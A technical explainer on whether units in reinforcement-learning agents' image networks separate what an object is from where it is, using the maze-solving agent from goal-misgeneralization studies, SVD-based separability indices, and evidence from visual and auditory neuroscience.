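# Do the visual features learned by reinforcement learning agents separate what an object is from where it is?

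## The question, and how an agent's visual network is built

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by rewarding it for the results of its actions. In many agents, a neural network takes in an image of the scene and outputs the next move. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents of this kind to steer a mouse through a video-game maze, rewarding them only for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner or in a limited region around it. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often passed it and headed for the corner. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue something other than what its designers meant to reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization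 via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a simplified maze of the same kind as a test case, credits the idea for the task to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these agents, which was trained with the cheese always within the top-right five-by-five squares. Its network turns each image into many thousands of intermediate numbers, each the output of one unit. Some units become active when there is cheese in the maze. If a unit was active throughout training, its activity might indicate cheese, or the top-right corner, or cheese only when the cheese is in the top-right corner. An experimenter cannot tell which from the training images, because they never show cheese anywhere else, and so has to move objects about and record the unit's activity.

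| Object and place | Unit for cheese anywhere | Unit for the corner, whatever is there | Unit for cheese in the corner only | Unit for cheese in the corner and the mouse elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, top right | active | active | active | active |
| Cheese, bottom left | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Mouse, top right | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| Mouse, bottom left | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |

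A response is separable if it is the product of a preference among objects and a preference among places. The unit for cheese anywhere is separable because it prefers one object and weights all places equally. The corner unit is separable because it prefers one place and weights all objects equally. The unit for cheese in the corner is also separable, since it multiplies a preference for cheese by a preference for the corner. The unit in the last column is inseparable because its favoured object changes with the place, which no such product can produce.

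The same question arises for every unit in every agent that acts on images. Do the visual features learned through reinforcement learning mostly separate what an object is from where it is? If so, is it easier to tell what the agent is pursuing? Two short lists, one of objects and one of places, are enough to describe how a separable unit responds to single objects, while an inseparable unit may need an entry for every combination of object and place. No survey has yet counted separable units in trained agents, so the evidence has to come from studies done for other purposes.

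### Agents, rewards and random levels

At each step an agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward, which is usually zero. Its policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability, given the observation. Its value function estimates the reward still to come. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) defines the value of a state as the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward and r₁ the one after it. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The only reward in the maze is ten points for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The value is therefore higher when the mouse is about to reach the cheese than when it has far to go.

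The maze agent observes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has five actions: moving in each of the four directions and standing still. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes using proximal policy optimization, a common method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. No one specifies that an intermediate unit should respond to cheese or corners; whatever it responds to is a by-product of the adjustments that increased reward.

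The maze comes from Procgen, a collection of 16 simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built to test whether agents can handle levels they have not seen before (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program generates every level at random, varying the layout, the artwork and the positions of things. Without that variety, agents tend to memorize. When Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, the agents made good progress through the early levels but did badly when the levels came in random order. With random levels, an agent could need to train on as many as 10,000 before it did as well on new levels as on its training levels.

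In the standard Maze game, a mouse and a single piece of cheese appear in mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. CoinRun is a platform game with a coin at the far right of the level, and Heist is a maze in which coloured keys open coloured locks. Random placement matters for separating "what" from "where" because an agent that sees an object in many places benefits from features that work in all of them. Langosco and colleagues kept the maze walls random but stopped varying the cheese's position in this way.

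### From pixels to actions

Agents trained on Procgen usually process the image with a convolutional network. Each convolutional layer has a set of small filters, which are grids of weights, typically three wide and three high. The layer multiplies the values in one patch of the image by a filter's weights, adds up the products, and repeats this at every other position. A filter applied across the whole image is called a channel, and the grid of results is the channel's activation map. A layer with 32 channels turns one image into 32 activation maps, and each filter in the next layer takes all of them as input.

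A unit is one channel at one position. If a channel tracks cheese, a spot of high values moves across its map as the cheese moves across the maze. But any single unit in that map is active only while the cheese is near the unit's position.

Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, and moving the window two positions at a time halves the map's width and height. Average pooling takes the mean instead. In a dense layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of every number in the previous layer, and the units are not arranged in a grid.

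Espeholt and colleagues combined these parts in a network with 15 convolutional layers, now called IMPALA after their training system. Cobbe and colleagues made it the default for Procgen, and *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the standard image encoder there. The network has three blocks, each with one convolutional layer, a max-pooling step and two residual blocks. A residual block is a pair of convolutional layers whose output the network adds to their input. The basic version has 16 channels in the first block and 32 in each of the others. The last block outputs 32 maps of 8 by 8 values, or 2,048 numbers. A dense layer condenses these into 256 numbers, from which the network computes both the policy and the value. The maze agent's network follows the same plan but is wider, with 128 channels in the second block and 3.5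 million weights in all.

Much of the network's ability to treat positions differently comes from the dense layer, which has a separate weight for every combination of channel and position. High values in a cheese channel can favour one action at the top right and another at the bottom left. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) count 626,256 weights in the basic network, about 84 per cent of them in this layer. They propose averaging each map to a single number before the dense layer, which is called global average pooling. The dense layer then receives the average strength of each channel but not the layout of its map, although convolutional layers can still pick up some information about absolute position from the edges of the image.

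### How much of the image one unit depends on

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input to which it responds, together with how strongly each part drives it. The weights determine these strengths, but the network's design alone determines the field's maximum extent, which Trumpp and colleagues calculate layer by layer. A filter k positions wide adds (k − 1) × j pixels to the field's width, where j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. Pooling with a step of two doubles j for all later layers.

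In the first block, each unit in the convolutional layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide. Pooling widens the field to 5 pixels and doubles the spacing between units to 2. Four more convolutional layers then add 4 pixels each, for a total of 21. In the second block, the first convolutional layer widens the field to 25 pixels, and pooling widens it to 29 and doubles the spacing to 4. The two convolutional layers in the first residual block then add 8 pixels each, for a total of 45. These figures do not depend on the number of channels, so they also hold for the maze agent, which has more channels.

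| Point in the network | Grid for a 64-pixel image | Pixels between neighbouring units | Width of receptive field in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of first block | 32 × 32 | 2 | 21 |
| Second block, after its first residual block | 16 × 16 | 4 | 45 |
| End of second block | 16 × 16 | 4 | 61 |
| End of third block | 8 × 8 | 8 | 141 |

Mini and colleagues made most of their measurements after the first residual block of the second block. The image shows a grid of 25 by 25 squares on 64 pixels, so a unit's 45-pixel field there spans between 17 and 18 squares. The unit can respond to cheese at its own position and still be influenced by walls, the mouse, or the edge of the maze far away. By the end of the third block, the field is so wide that even a corner unit can depend on the entire image. The design at that depth allows a unit to prefer one object on the left and another on the right,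 but whether trained units do so has to be measured.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers have two main ways to find out what a network's activity represents. The first is to train a probe, a simple classifier that is usually a weighted sum with a threshold, to read some fact from the activations, such as whether the cheese is in the left or right half of the maze. If the probe succeeds on images it was not trained on, the activations contain that fact in an accessible form, but the agent may not use it.

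An intervention tests whether the agent uses a feature by changing activations or weights while the network runs and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes. In a procedure they call resampling, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the values of certain channels with values recorded in another. If those channels matter only through the position of the cheese, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should leave the agent's moves unchanged, and values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should send the agent towards that other place. They also set a single activation, in channel 55, to a high value, out of 32,768 activations at that layer. And they recorded the activations for one maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the network's activity during a run. The edits partly steered the agent, which is evidence that the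 channels affect its choices.

### Where the words "what" and "where" come from

The terms "what" and "where" predate these networks. In 1982 the neuroscientists Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin proposed that visual information in the primate brain leaves the primary visual cortex along two pathways. The ventral pathway runs to the temporal lobe and recognizes objects ("what"), while the dorsal pathway runs to the parietal lobe and locates them ("where"). *Insights from the Evolving Model of Two Cortical Visual Pathways* (Baker and Kravitz, 2024) recounts the central evidence, which came from monkeys with brain lesions. In one task a monkey had to choose whichever of two covered food wells was closer to a landmark. In another it had to choose a particular object by its appearance. Parietal lesions mainly impaired performance on the landmark task, and temporal lesions mainly impaired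 performance on the object task.

Ten years later, Melvyn Goodale and David Milner revised the scheme in *Separate visual pathways for perception and action* (1992). They kept the two pathways but argued that the dorsal one guides actions, such as shaping the hand to pick something up, while the ventral one serves perception. *The Visual Brain in Action* (Milner and Goodale, 1998) describes at length their best-known case, D.F., a patient who could not report the orientation of a slot but could easily post a card through it. In *‘What’ and ‘where’ in the human brain*, Ungerleider and Haxby (1994) objected that D.F.'s brain damage was diffuse, so it was unclear which regions supported the intact abilities. They added that patients with parietal damage misjudge positions and distances in ways that poor control of movement does not explain.

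Later anatomical work suggests that both versions are too simple. Baker and Kravitz describe two densely interconnected networks, with feedback at every stage and links between them, and they object to the old assumption that the brain represents objects independently of spatial information.

This division of labour is between areas of the brain, whereas separability describes how a single neuron or unit responds. A neuron in the ventral pathway may favour faces in one part of its receptive field and hands in another, which would make it inseparable even if the pathways divide the work cleanly. The IMPALA-style network has only one pathway, and every layer handles objects and positions together, so any separation of "what" from "where" has to appear in the responses of its units.

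## What it means for a response to be separable, and how it is measured

To find out whether a unit is separable, an experimenter shows the network several objects at several places, one object at a time. The unit's responses go into a table with a row for each object and a column for each place. If the unit is separable, its response R to object o at place p is its preference f for the object times its preference g for the place:

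R(o, p) = f(o) × g(p)

In such a table, all rows are multiples of one another, and so are all columns. *Spectral-temporal processing of naturalistic sounds in monkeys and humans* uses the same definition for neurons that respond to two features of a sound.

The table below gives the responses of three invented units to objects A, B and C. Each cell lists the unit's responses to the object at the left, middle and right of the image.

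| Object | Product unit | Switching unit | Sum unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 5, 6, 4.5 |
| B | 2, 4, 1 | 0, 3, 0 | 3, 4, 2.5 |
| C | 1, 2, 0.5 | 0, 0, 3 | 2, 3, 1.5 |

The product unit multiplies the object preferences f = (4, 2, 1) by the place preferences g = (1, 2, 0.5). The sum unit adds the same two lists. The switching unit responds most strongly to A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right.

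### The separability index

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard procedure that rewrites any table as a sum of product tables. It starts with the product table closest to the data, meaning the one that leaves the smallest total squared error. It subtracts this table, finds the closest product table to the remainder, and continues until nothing is left. A 3-by-3 table never needs more than three rounds. The size of each product table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is called a singular value. The squares of the singular values s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on add up to the sum of the squared entries of the original table. The separability index is the first one's share of that total:

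index = s₁² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The product unit's squared entries add up to 110.25. The first round accounts for all of this, so the index is 1. The switching unit has three singular values of 3, so its index is 9/27, or 1/3, which is the lowest possible index for a 3-by-3 table. In general, the minimum is 1 divided by the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

The sum unit scores 0.997 because the first product table accounts for 127.37 of a total of 127.75. Yet the rows of the unit's response table are not multiples of one another. Object A produces 2.5 times the response of C on the left, twice the response in the middle and three times on the right.

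The other common test uses only the row and column totals. The predicted value of an entry is its row total times its column total, divided by the total of the whole table. Averages work equally well. For a separable unit the prediction is exact. For example, the prediction for the product unit's response to A on the left is 14 × 7 / 24.5 = 4. For the switching unit the prediction is 1 in every cell, which captures none of the pattern. For the sum unit the largest error is for A in the middle, where the prediction is 6.4 and the true value is 6. If positive and negative responses cancel, the grand total can be zero and the test fails, whereas SVD still works.

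*The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* (Neri, 2018) describes both tests. Its 4-by-4 tables record measures of human vision, such as the randomness in people's judgements, at different levels of image contrast and signal strength. The same mathematics applies to any quantity that depends on two factors.

A quicker check multiplies the row and column that pass through the strongest response. Massoudi, Van Wanrooij and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrotemporal Response Properties of Core Auditory Cortex Neurons in Awake Monkey*, used this check alongside SVD and correlated the product with the measured responses. For the switching unit, the product would recover only one of the three peaks.

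Published scores are hard to compare because researchers use similar names for different quantities. Ratan Murty and Arun (2018), in *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes in single inferior temporal neurons*, divide the first singular value by the sum of all the singular values, without squaring them. They call the result a share of variance, although only the squares add up to the table's total. Massoudi and colleagues report an inseparability index, which is 1 minus the same share computed from squared singular values.

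| Measure | Product unit | Switching unit | Sum unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the squares | 1 | 0.333 | 0.997 |
| Share without squaring (Ratan Murty and Arun) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.948 |
| 1 minus the share of the squares (Massoudi and colleagues) | 0 | 0.667 | 0.003 |

Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need…*, use "separability index" for a correlation between –1 and 1. They split each neuron's data in half, computed the product table that best fit one half, and correlated it with the other half. A score of 0.7 does not mean that a product accounts for 70 per cent of the table.

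### Telling multiplication from addition

The sum unit scores so high because products and sums are nearly the same when preferences vary only moderately around their averages. Suppose that F and G are a unit's average preferences over objects and places, and that a particular object and place differ from these averages by a and b. Their product is then

(F + a) × (G + b) = FG + aG + bF + ab

The first term is constant, the second depends only on the object and the third only on the place, so an additive unit can match all three. It cannot match the interaction, ab. To show how small the difference can be, Ratan Murty and Arun generated two sets of 100 random numbers with a mean of 10, like the firing rates of neurons. The sums and products had a correlation of 0.98. When they compared the two models on 307 neurons from monkeys, the errors differed significantly in only 46.

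A constant baseline can hide even a complete change of preference. If the switching unit's responses all increase by 10, its table has 13 on the diagonal and 10 everywhere else. The index rises from 0.333 to 0.984, although the unit still responds most to a different object at each place. Kanth and Ray (2024), in *Gamma Responses to Colored Natural Stimuli…*, allowed for a baseline by fitting a constant plus a product. They studied how a rhythm in the electrical activity of monkeys' visual cortex depends on pairs of image features, such as colour and brightness.

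Subtracting averages removes both the baseline and the additive part. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table. What remains is the interaction:

- For the sum unit, every entry is zero.
- For the product unit, the remainder is a table of the products a × b, which is itself separable and has an index of 1.
- For the switching unit, the remainder has 2 on the diagonal and –1 elsewhere, and its index is 0.5. Adding a baseline does not change this.

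A unit can have a separable remainder without being purely multiplicative. Its response could be the sum of its two preferences plus a small product of them. In a pure product, the averages also determine the size of the remainder, because each entry must equal its row's deviation from the grand average times its column's deviation, divided by the grand average. The remainder is usually small, so a little noise can hide it. For the product unit, it makes up only 5 per cent of the table's squared size.

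Cross-validation fits a model to some of the data and scores it on the rest, so that fitting noise doesn't raise the score. Ratan Murty and Arun showed monkeys ten objects in nine versions each, which differed in size, position, rotation or viewpoint. They fitted each neuron's responses on odd-numbered trials with a product and with a sum. Both models have 19 unknowns, ten for the objects and nine for the versions, so neither is more flexible. They then correlated each model's predictions with the responses on even-numbered trials, and divided by the correlation between the odd and even trials. A score near 1 means that the model predicts the responses about as well as repeating the measurement would. When they built both models from the average responses to each object and each version, the product scored 1.10 on average and the sum 1.08. The difference was small but statistically significant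 across 111 neurons.

The gap was wider in *Stable readout of observed actions from format-dependent activity…*, which applies the same method to neurons that respond to actions shown in different visual formats. The median correlation with held-out trials was 0.38 for the product and 0.20 for the sum.

Artificial networks usually give the same response to the same image every time, so there are no odd and even trials to compare. For these networks, Ratan Murty and Arun left out one cell of the table at a time and predicted it from the others. SVD needs a complete table, so they used the row and column averages for the product model as well.

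Whether a response adds or multiplies its object and place signals can affect how well both can be read out. In a sum, a strong object signal can mask a weak place signal, whereas in a product even a weak signal rescales the whole response. Ratan Murty and Arun fitted sums and products to the same recordings, then simulated a population of noisy neurons from each. A linear classifier identified the object correctly 96 per cent of the time from the multiplicative population and 87 per cent from the additive one. It identified the version of the image correctly 65 and 52 per cent of the time, respectively.

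The distinction also depends on where in the network the experimenter records. Many networks set negative values to zero between layers, which is called rectification. If a network subtracts 4 from the sum unit's responses and then rectifies them, only the row for object A is nonzero, with values of 1, 2 and 0.5. The result is perfectly separable, although the input was a sum. Similarly, taking logarithms turns any product of positive numbers into a sum. Recording nominally the same unit before and after rectification can therefore lead to different conclusions.

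### When the favourite object stays the favourite

Rank-order preservation is a weaker property than separability. It requires only that a unit's responses to the objects keep the same order at every place. Suppose a unit's responses at three places are 10, 10 and 10 to object A, 9, 1 and 5 to object B, and 0 throughout to object C. The order is always A, B, C, but both the ratio and the difference between the responses to A and B change from place to place, so the unit is neither a product nor a sum. Its separability index is still 0.94.

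Adding a place preference to a unit's object preferences always preserves their order, but multiplying by it does so only if the place preference is positive everywhere. Firing rates cannot be negative, but the activations of an artificial network can be, at least before rectification. If the place preference is negative at some location, the order of the objects is reversed there. A unit that responds most to cheese on the left can then respond least to cheese on the right and still have the maximum separability score of 1. A network's separability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the signs of the preferences.

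DiCarlo and Maunsell (2003) found that the response of a typical neuron in the front part of monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region for recognizing objects, fell by about 60 per cent between nearby positions, while the order of its preferences among objects hardly changed. Li and colleagues used simulations to test whether recognition depends more on preserving this order or on keeping the strength of the response steady across positions. They built artificial populations whose units responded to combinations of object and position, and trained linear classifiers to report which object was present, wherever it was. Some populations preserved the order of preferences across positions. In others, the researchers rotated the same kinds of response pattern so that the preferred object changed with position. Classifiers performed much better on the populations that preserved the order, and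 the amount a unit's response varied with position was a poor predictor of performance.

In another comparison, with several objects in view, strictly separable units did no better than units that only preserved the rank order. Li and colleagues caution that their tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Rank order may be enough to describe what a unit prefers, because if the order is preserved, "this unit prefers cheese to the mouse" is true at every place. Predicting how strongly the unit responds to cheese in a new place requires more, such as a product or a sum.

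### What raises or lowers the index

Noise usually lowers the index of a separable unit, because it varies from response to response in a way that a product cannot reproduce. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of the product unit's responses lowers its expected index from 1 to about 0.97, and a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to about 0.9. The index drops most when responses are weak. In *Contrast and Luminance Gain Control in the Macaque's Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, Raghavan, Kelly and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons that relay signals from the eye to the cortex. At low contrast, some responses were indistinguishable from noise, which could have made a separable neuron look inseparable. The researchers therefore excluded conditions in which their model fit the neuron too poorly.

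An agent's network has no noise of this kind, but differences in the agent's surroundings can have a similar effect. A unit in the maze agent may respond differently to cheese on the same square when the walls or the mouse are elsewhere. If each cell of the table comes from a different random maze, these differences lower the index. Averaging each cell over many mazes reduces the problem.

Small tables push the index up. It is always 1 with one place and at least 0.5 with two. Testing many places does not help if they are too close together. If the switching unit prefers A across the left third of the image, for example, testing twenty places within that third would make the unit look perfectly separable.

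A nearly empty table has the same effect. If a unit responds to one object at one place and to nothing else, its table is automatically a product, and the index is 1. The unit that responds only to cheese in the corner, for example, does not signal either cheese or the corner in general. Counting such units together with units that respond to cheese everywhere would give a misleading picture of how the network represents objects.

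Whether a score is high therefore depends on the size and contents of the table. Massoudi and colleagues simulated random 5-by-5 tables and found that fewer than 1 per cent scored above 0.7. But the entries in their tables can cancel one another, because each has a phase as well as a size. Chance scores are much higher when all the entries are positive. A large table of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an index of about 0.75, because a table with the same value in every entry already accounts for most of the sum of its squared entries. Kanth and Ray therefore compared each measured table with random tables of the same size, mean and variance. The measured tables had average scores between 0.94 and 0.99, and nearly all differed significantly from the random ones. Because tables built by adding row and column values also score far above chance, they separately compared how well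 a product and a sum fit the data.

SVD also cannot handle missing entries. Raghavan and colleagues could not display every contrast at every brightness on their monitor, so they analysed only the contrasts available at all brightness levels. The maze agent's training levels would leave most of the row for cheese empty, so an experimenter has to build new levels. Filling the gaps can bias the index in either direction. If an experimenter has not tested the product unit's response to A in the middle and enters 0 instead of the true value of 8, the index falls from 1 to 0.75. Entering the value that the other rows and columns predict biases the index upward, because it assumes that the unit is separable.

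Finally, each column has to mean the same thing for every object. Ratan Murty and Arun scaled and shifted their images so that all the objects matched in size and position. To test whether this mattered, they shuffled each object's responses among the versions, so the columns no longer corresponded across objects. A model based on the object alone then predicted the responses as well as the product did. A similar mismatch can arise in a video game if "left" refers to the left edge of a large object but the centre of a small one.

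### The answer depends on the choice of unit

So far we have taken the unit as given. But the next layer of a network takes weighted sums of many units, and an experimenter can study a weighted sum as easily as a single unit. For example, if one unit responds only to object A on the left and another responds only to object B on the right, both are separable. An experimenter could replace these two units with their sum and difference.

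| Object and place | A-left unit | B-right unit | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, right | 0 | 1 | 1 | –1 |
| Separability index | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new pair carries the same information as the original pair. Adding the difference to the sum and halving the result recovers the A-left unit, and subtracting the difference from the sum and halving the result recovers the B-right unit. Any layer that takes weighted sums could therefore use either pair equally well, even though both units in the original pair are separable and neither unit in the new pair is.

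For some pairs of units, no weighted sum is separable. Suppose one unit responds with 1 to A on the left and to B on the right, while another responds with 1 to B on the left and –1 to A on the right. Every weighted sum of these two has an index of 0.5, so the pair is inseparable however an experimenter divides it into units.

In a large layer, the opposite problem is more likely. Two objects at two places make a response table with four cells. If a layer contains four units and none of their tables is a weighted sum of the others, an experimenter can recombine them into four new units that each respond to only one object at one place, and all of these are separable. The layer that Mini and colleagues studied in the maze agent has far more activations than most response tables have cells. Finding some separable combinations in such a layer is weak evidence about what the agent has learned.

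In *Space–time codependence of retinal ganglion cells…*, Cowan, Sabharwal and Wu (2016) measured how cells in the mouse retina respond to light at different times and at different distances from the centre of the receptive field. For most cells, two product tables described the responses better than one, even after a penalty for extra complexity, so the cells were inseparable. But the researchers could model these responses as sums of up to five separable components, with different timing in the centre and in the surrounding region. A cell's response can therefore be inseparable as a whole even though each of its components is separable.

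Individual neurons and channels are less arbitrary units to measure than most weighted sums of them. A neuron is a physical cell that sends its own signals. In an artificial network, rectification acts on each channel at each position separately, so replacing channels with their sums and differences before that step would change what the network computes. But a channel can still yield different tables, depending on whether the experimenter records its value at one position or adds up its whole activation map.

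Whether a probe's output is separable depends partly on what the experimenter trains it to find. A successful probe for "cheese is present" gives roughly the same output wherever the cheese is, so its output is close to separable by design. A probe for "cheese on the left or mouse on the right" will be inseparable if it succeeds. Both probes can work on the same activations, so the number of separable probes mostly reflects which probes the experimenter chose to train.

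A sparse autoencoder finds weighted sums without such labels. It is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It converts each set of activations into a longer list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero. It then reconstructs the activations by adding up one fixed pattern for each active latent. Its training penalizes reconstruction errors and, in the usual design, activity in the latents.

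This method could recover the original pair from the sum and difference units above. Their activations are (1, 1) for A on the left and (1, –1) for B on the right, so two latents with these patterns can reconstruct both cases with only one latent active at a time. An experimenter would then count no separable units among the channels but two among the latents. But the same pressure towards few active latents can also split a general cheese feature into many latents that each respond to cheese in one place. Each of these latents would have an index of 1 because its table is nearly empty.

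## What recordings from animal brains found

In recordings from animals, the units are usually single neurons, and much of the early work on their separability concerned space and time. A neuron in the visual system responds to light at certain places after a delay, so its response table can have a row for each place and a column for each delay between a flash and the response. This table is called the neuron's space-time receptive field. If the field is separable, a single spatial pattern strengthens and fades over time and may swap its light and dark regions, but it keeps the same shape. In an inseparable field, the pattern changes over time, for example by sliding sideways.

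### Why cells that prefer a direction of motion are inseparable

Suppose a cell adds up signals from two places. A flash on the left drives the cell two time steps later, and a flash on the right drives it one step later. If a spot of light moves right, it reaches the left place first and the two signals arrive together, but if it moves left, they arrive at different times. In a second cell, both places have the same time course, with each flash adding 1 to the response after one step and another 1 after two steps. The table gives both cells' responses at time steps 1, 2 and 3.

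| Cell | Spot moves rightwards | Spot moves leftwards |
|---|---|---|
| Different delay at each place (inseparable) | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Same time course at both places (separable) | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

The general argument is easiest to see with a drifting grating, a pattern of parallel stripes that moves at constant speed. A linear cell's response is a weighted sum of the light at each place and delay. If the cell's field is separable, the size of its response to the grating is the product of two numbers, one that depends on the width of the stripes and one that depends on how often a stripe passes any given point. Neither number changes when the stripes reverse direction, so the cell responds equally strongly to both directions. Applying a threshold afterwards cannot create a difference between directions, although it can exaggerate an existing one.

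A receptive field can be inseparable in space and time without favouring any direction of motion. Many cells in the retina respond to light in a central spot and are suppressed by light in a ring around it. If the ring acts more slowly than the centre, the field is inseparable, but it is symmetric around its centre and so favours no direction.

According to *Synaptic and intrinsic mechanisms underlying development of cortical direction selectivity*, the usual explanation for direction preferences in the visual cortex is an arrangement of delays like the first cell's, in which the inputs with the longest delays come from the places that the moving object reaches first. In ferrets, neurons have only a very weak preference for direction when the eyes open. The preference develops over the following weeks and requires visual experience.

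DeAngelis, Ohzawa and Freeman (1993), in *Spatiotemporal Organization of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in the Cat’s Striate Cortex. I*, measured the space-time fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. Simple cells have distinct regions that respond to light and to dark. The researchers flashed small bright and dark bars at random places, usually for 40 milliseconds each. Whenever a cell fired, they noted which bar had been on the screen a set time earlier, and they repeated the analysis for a range of delays. As the delay increased, the regions stayed in place in some cells, but in others they drifted sideways, so that the same place responded to light at one delay and to dark at another.

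For one analysis, DeAngelis and colleagues needed cells whose fields were at least nearly separable. They selected cells with a direction-selectivity score below 0.2 and did not use singular value decomposition to count the separable ones. In adult cats, 43 of 91 cells (47 per cent) qualified. The shares were almost the same in kittens, at 29 of 63 cells at eight weeks and 37 of 79 at four weeks. These figures probably overstate the share of strictly separable cells, because the cutoff allows a slight preference for one direction and an inseparable cell can have no preference at all. *Receptive-field dynamics in the central visual pathways* (1995), a review that also covers the relay between the eye and the cortex, concludes that the spatial structure of the field changes over time in a majority of cells.

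The link between the shape of a cell's field and its direction preference depends on the cell being roughly linear. DeAngelis, Ohzawa and Freeman (1993) tested this in a companion paper, *Spatiotemporal Organization of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in the Cat’s Striate Cortex. II*, by comparing responses to brief flashes with responses to gratings, which a linear cell's field should predict. The predictions were accurate enough to estimate each cell's preferred stripe width and flicker speed from its field. According to the summary in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, inseparable simple cells prefer a direction and separable ones do not, and the preferred direction matches the tilt of the field on a plot of space against time.

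In *Dynamic predictive coding*, an artificial network learned to predict visual input by reducing its errors. Its lower level developed both separable and inseparable fields similar to those of the cat, although no one had specified either type in advance.

### Retina and hearing

Inseparable fields already occur in the eye. Cowan and colleagues recorded from 805 mouse ganglion cells, which carry the retina's output. Two product tables described most of the fields better than one, but the researchers classified a cell as inseparable only if the two-product description was at least 100 times likelier. By that standard, 24.1 per cent of the cells were inseparable. Before testing each field, they averaged it over rings around its centre, which reduces noise but also removes any difference between left and right. Differences of that kind produce a preference for direction.

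In hearing, the two factors are usually pitch and time, and an inseparable neuron may respond to rising tones more than to falling ones. Massoudi and colleagues played monkeys sounds whose peaks of loudness moved up or down in pitch at various speeds. They classified only five of the 75 neurons they analysed in the auditory cortex, or 7 per cent, as inseparable. Previous recordings in monkeys had found about 30 per cent in the auditory midbrain, an earlier stage of processing.

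Inseparable neurons are thus less common at the later stage of auditory processing, but in vision they seem to be more common in the primary visual cortex than in the retina. The difference in vision may not reflect a real trend, because it comes from comparing cats with mice using different tests. Still, these results give no reason to expect the share of separable neurons to rise or fall steadily from one stage to the next.

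### Objects and positions in the inferior temporal cortex

A neuron that signals direction of motion has to combine place and time inseparably. To recognize objects, however, an animal has to identify the same object in many positions. The inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the "what" pathway in monkeys, is therefore a natural area to search for neurons that separate identity from position.

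Ratan Murty and Arun ran five experiments there. The first, described above, used ten objects in nine versions each. They recorded from 127 neurons in two monkeys that kept their eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for a fifth of a second. Each object appeared in only three positions, a reference and two shifted ones, so only 20 of the 90 images showed a shifted object.

The researchers first tested which factors affected each neuron. In 83 cells (65 per cent), both the object and the version of the image had a detectable effect on the response. In 23 cells (18 per cent), only the object did. These 23 cells may be fully invariant, but they distinguished objects poorly. Their average selectivity was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for cells affected by both factors, on a scale from 0 (equal responses to all objects) to 1 (a response to only one). Linear classifiers identified the object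 correctly 22 per cent of the time from the object-only cells and 43 per cent of the time from the others, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Weak responses may explain part of this difference, since an effect of position is harder to detect in a neuron that responds weakly to everything.

A neuron affected by both factors may still not be separable, because its preferred object could change with position. The evidence for separability comes from fitting models to the responses. A model that multiplied object and version preferences fitted considerably better than a model that used only the object or only the version. In the 112 neurons with reliable responses, the product model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.55 with responses on trials left out of the fit. Relative to the correlation between the two halves of the data, this gives the score of 1.10 reported above. When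 the researchers scored each type of change separately, the model did about equally well on all of them, with scores of 1.07 for size, 1.05 for position, and 1.02 for both rotation and viewpoint.

Ratan Murty and Arun conclude that the product explains virtually all the systematic variation in the responses. This may be too strong. Fitting the product requires estimating only 19 unknowns from 90 average responses, so much of the noise in the odd trials cancels out. Its predictions can then match the even trials better than the odd trials themselves do. The reported averages imply a correlation of about 0.5 between the two halves of the data. At that noise level, a neuron whose true response was exactly a product would be expected to score about 1.3. Since the reported score is 1.10, some neurons could still change their object preferences from one version of the image to another.

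In three further experiments, the researchers rotated objects and faces in depth. The product again fitted best, but only when the views of different objects corresponded. In one experiment, most objects had a single narrow view, such as an animal seen head-on, and the researchers lined up the objects by that view. When they added objects with two narrow views, the neurons' responses were no longer separable.

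In these four experiments, one model fitted significantly better than the other for 46 of the 307 neurons. The product fitted better for 38 of them and the sum for eight. When the researchers fitted a weighted mixture of the two models, the product received significantly more weight than the sum, and the mixture fitted no better than the product alone. The evidence therefore shows a tendency towards multiplication across the population, but either model could still describe the other 261 neurons.

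Whether neurons multiply rather than add could still affect what other brain areas can read out. In Ratan Murty and Arun's simulations, a population made up entirely of products reached 96 per cent accuracy, against 87 per cent for one made up entirely of sums. If real neurons lie between these extremes, the real population's advantage over an additive one is probably smaller.

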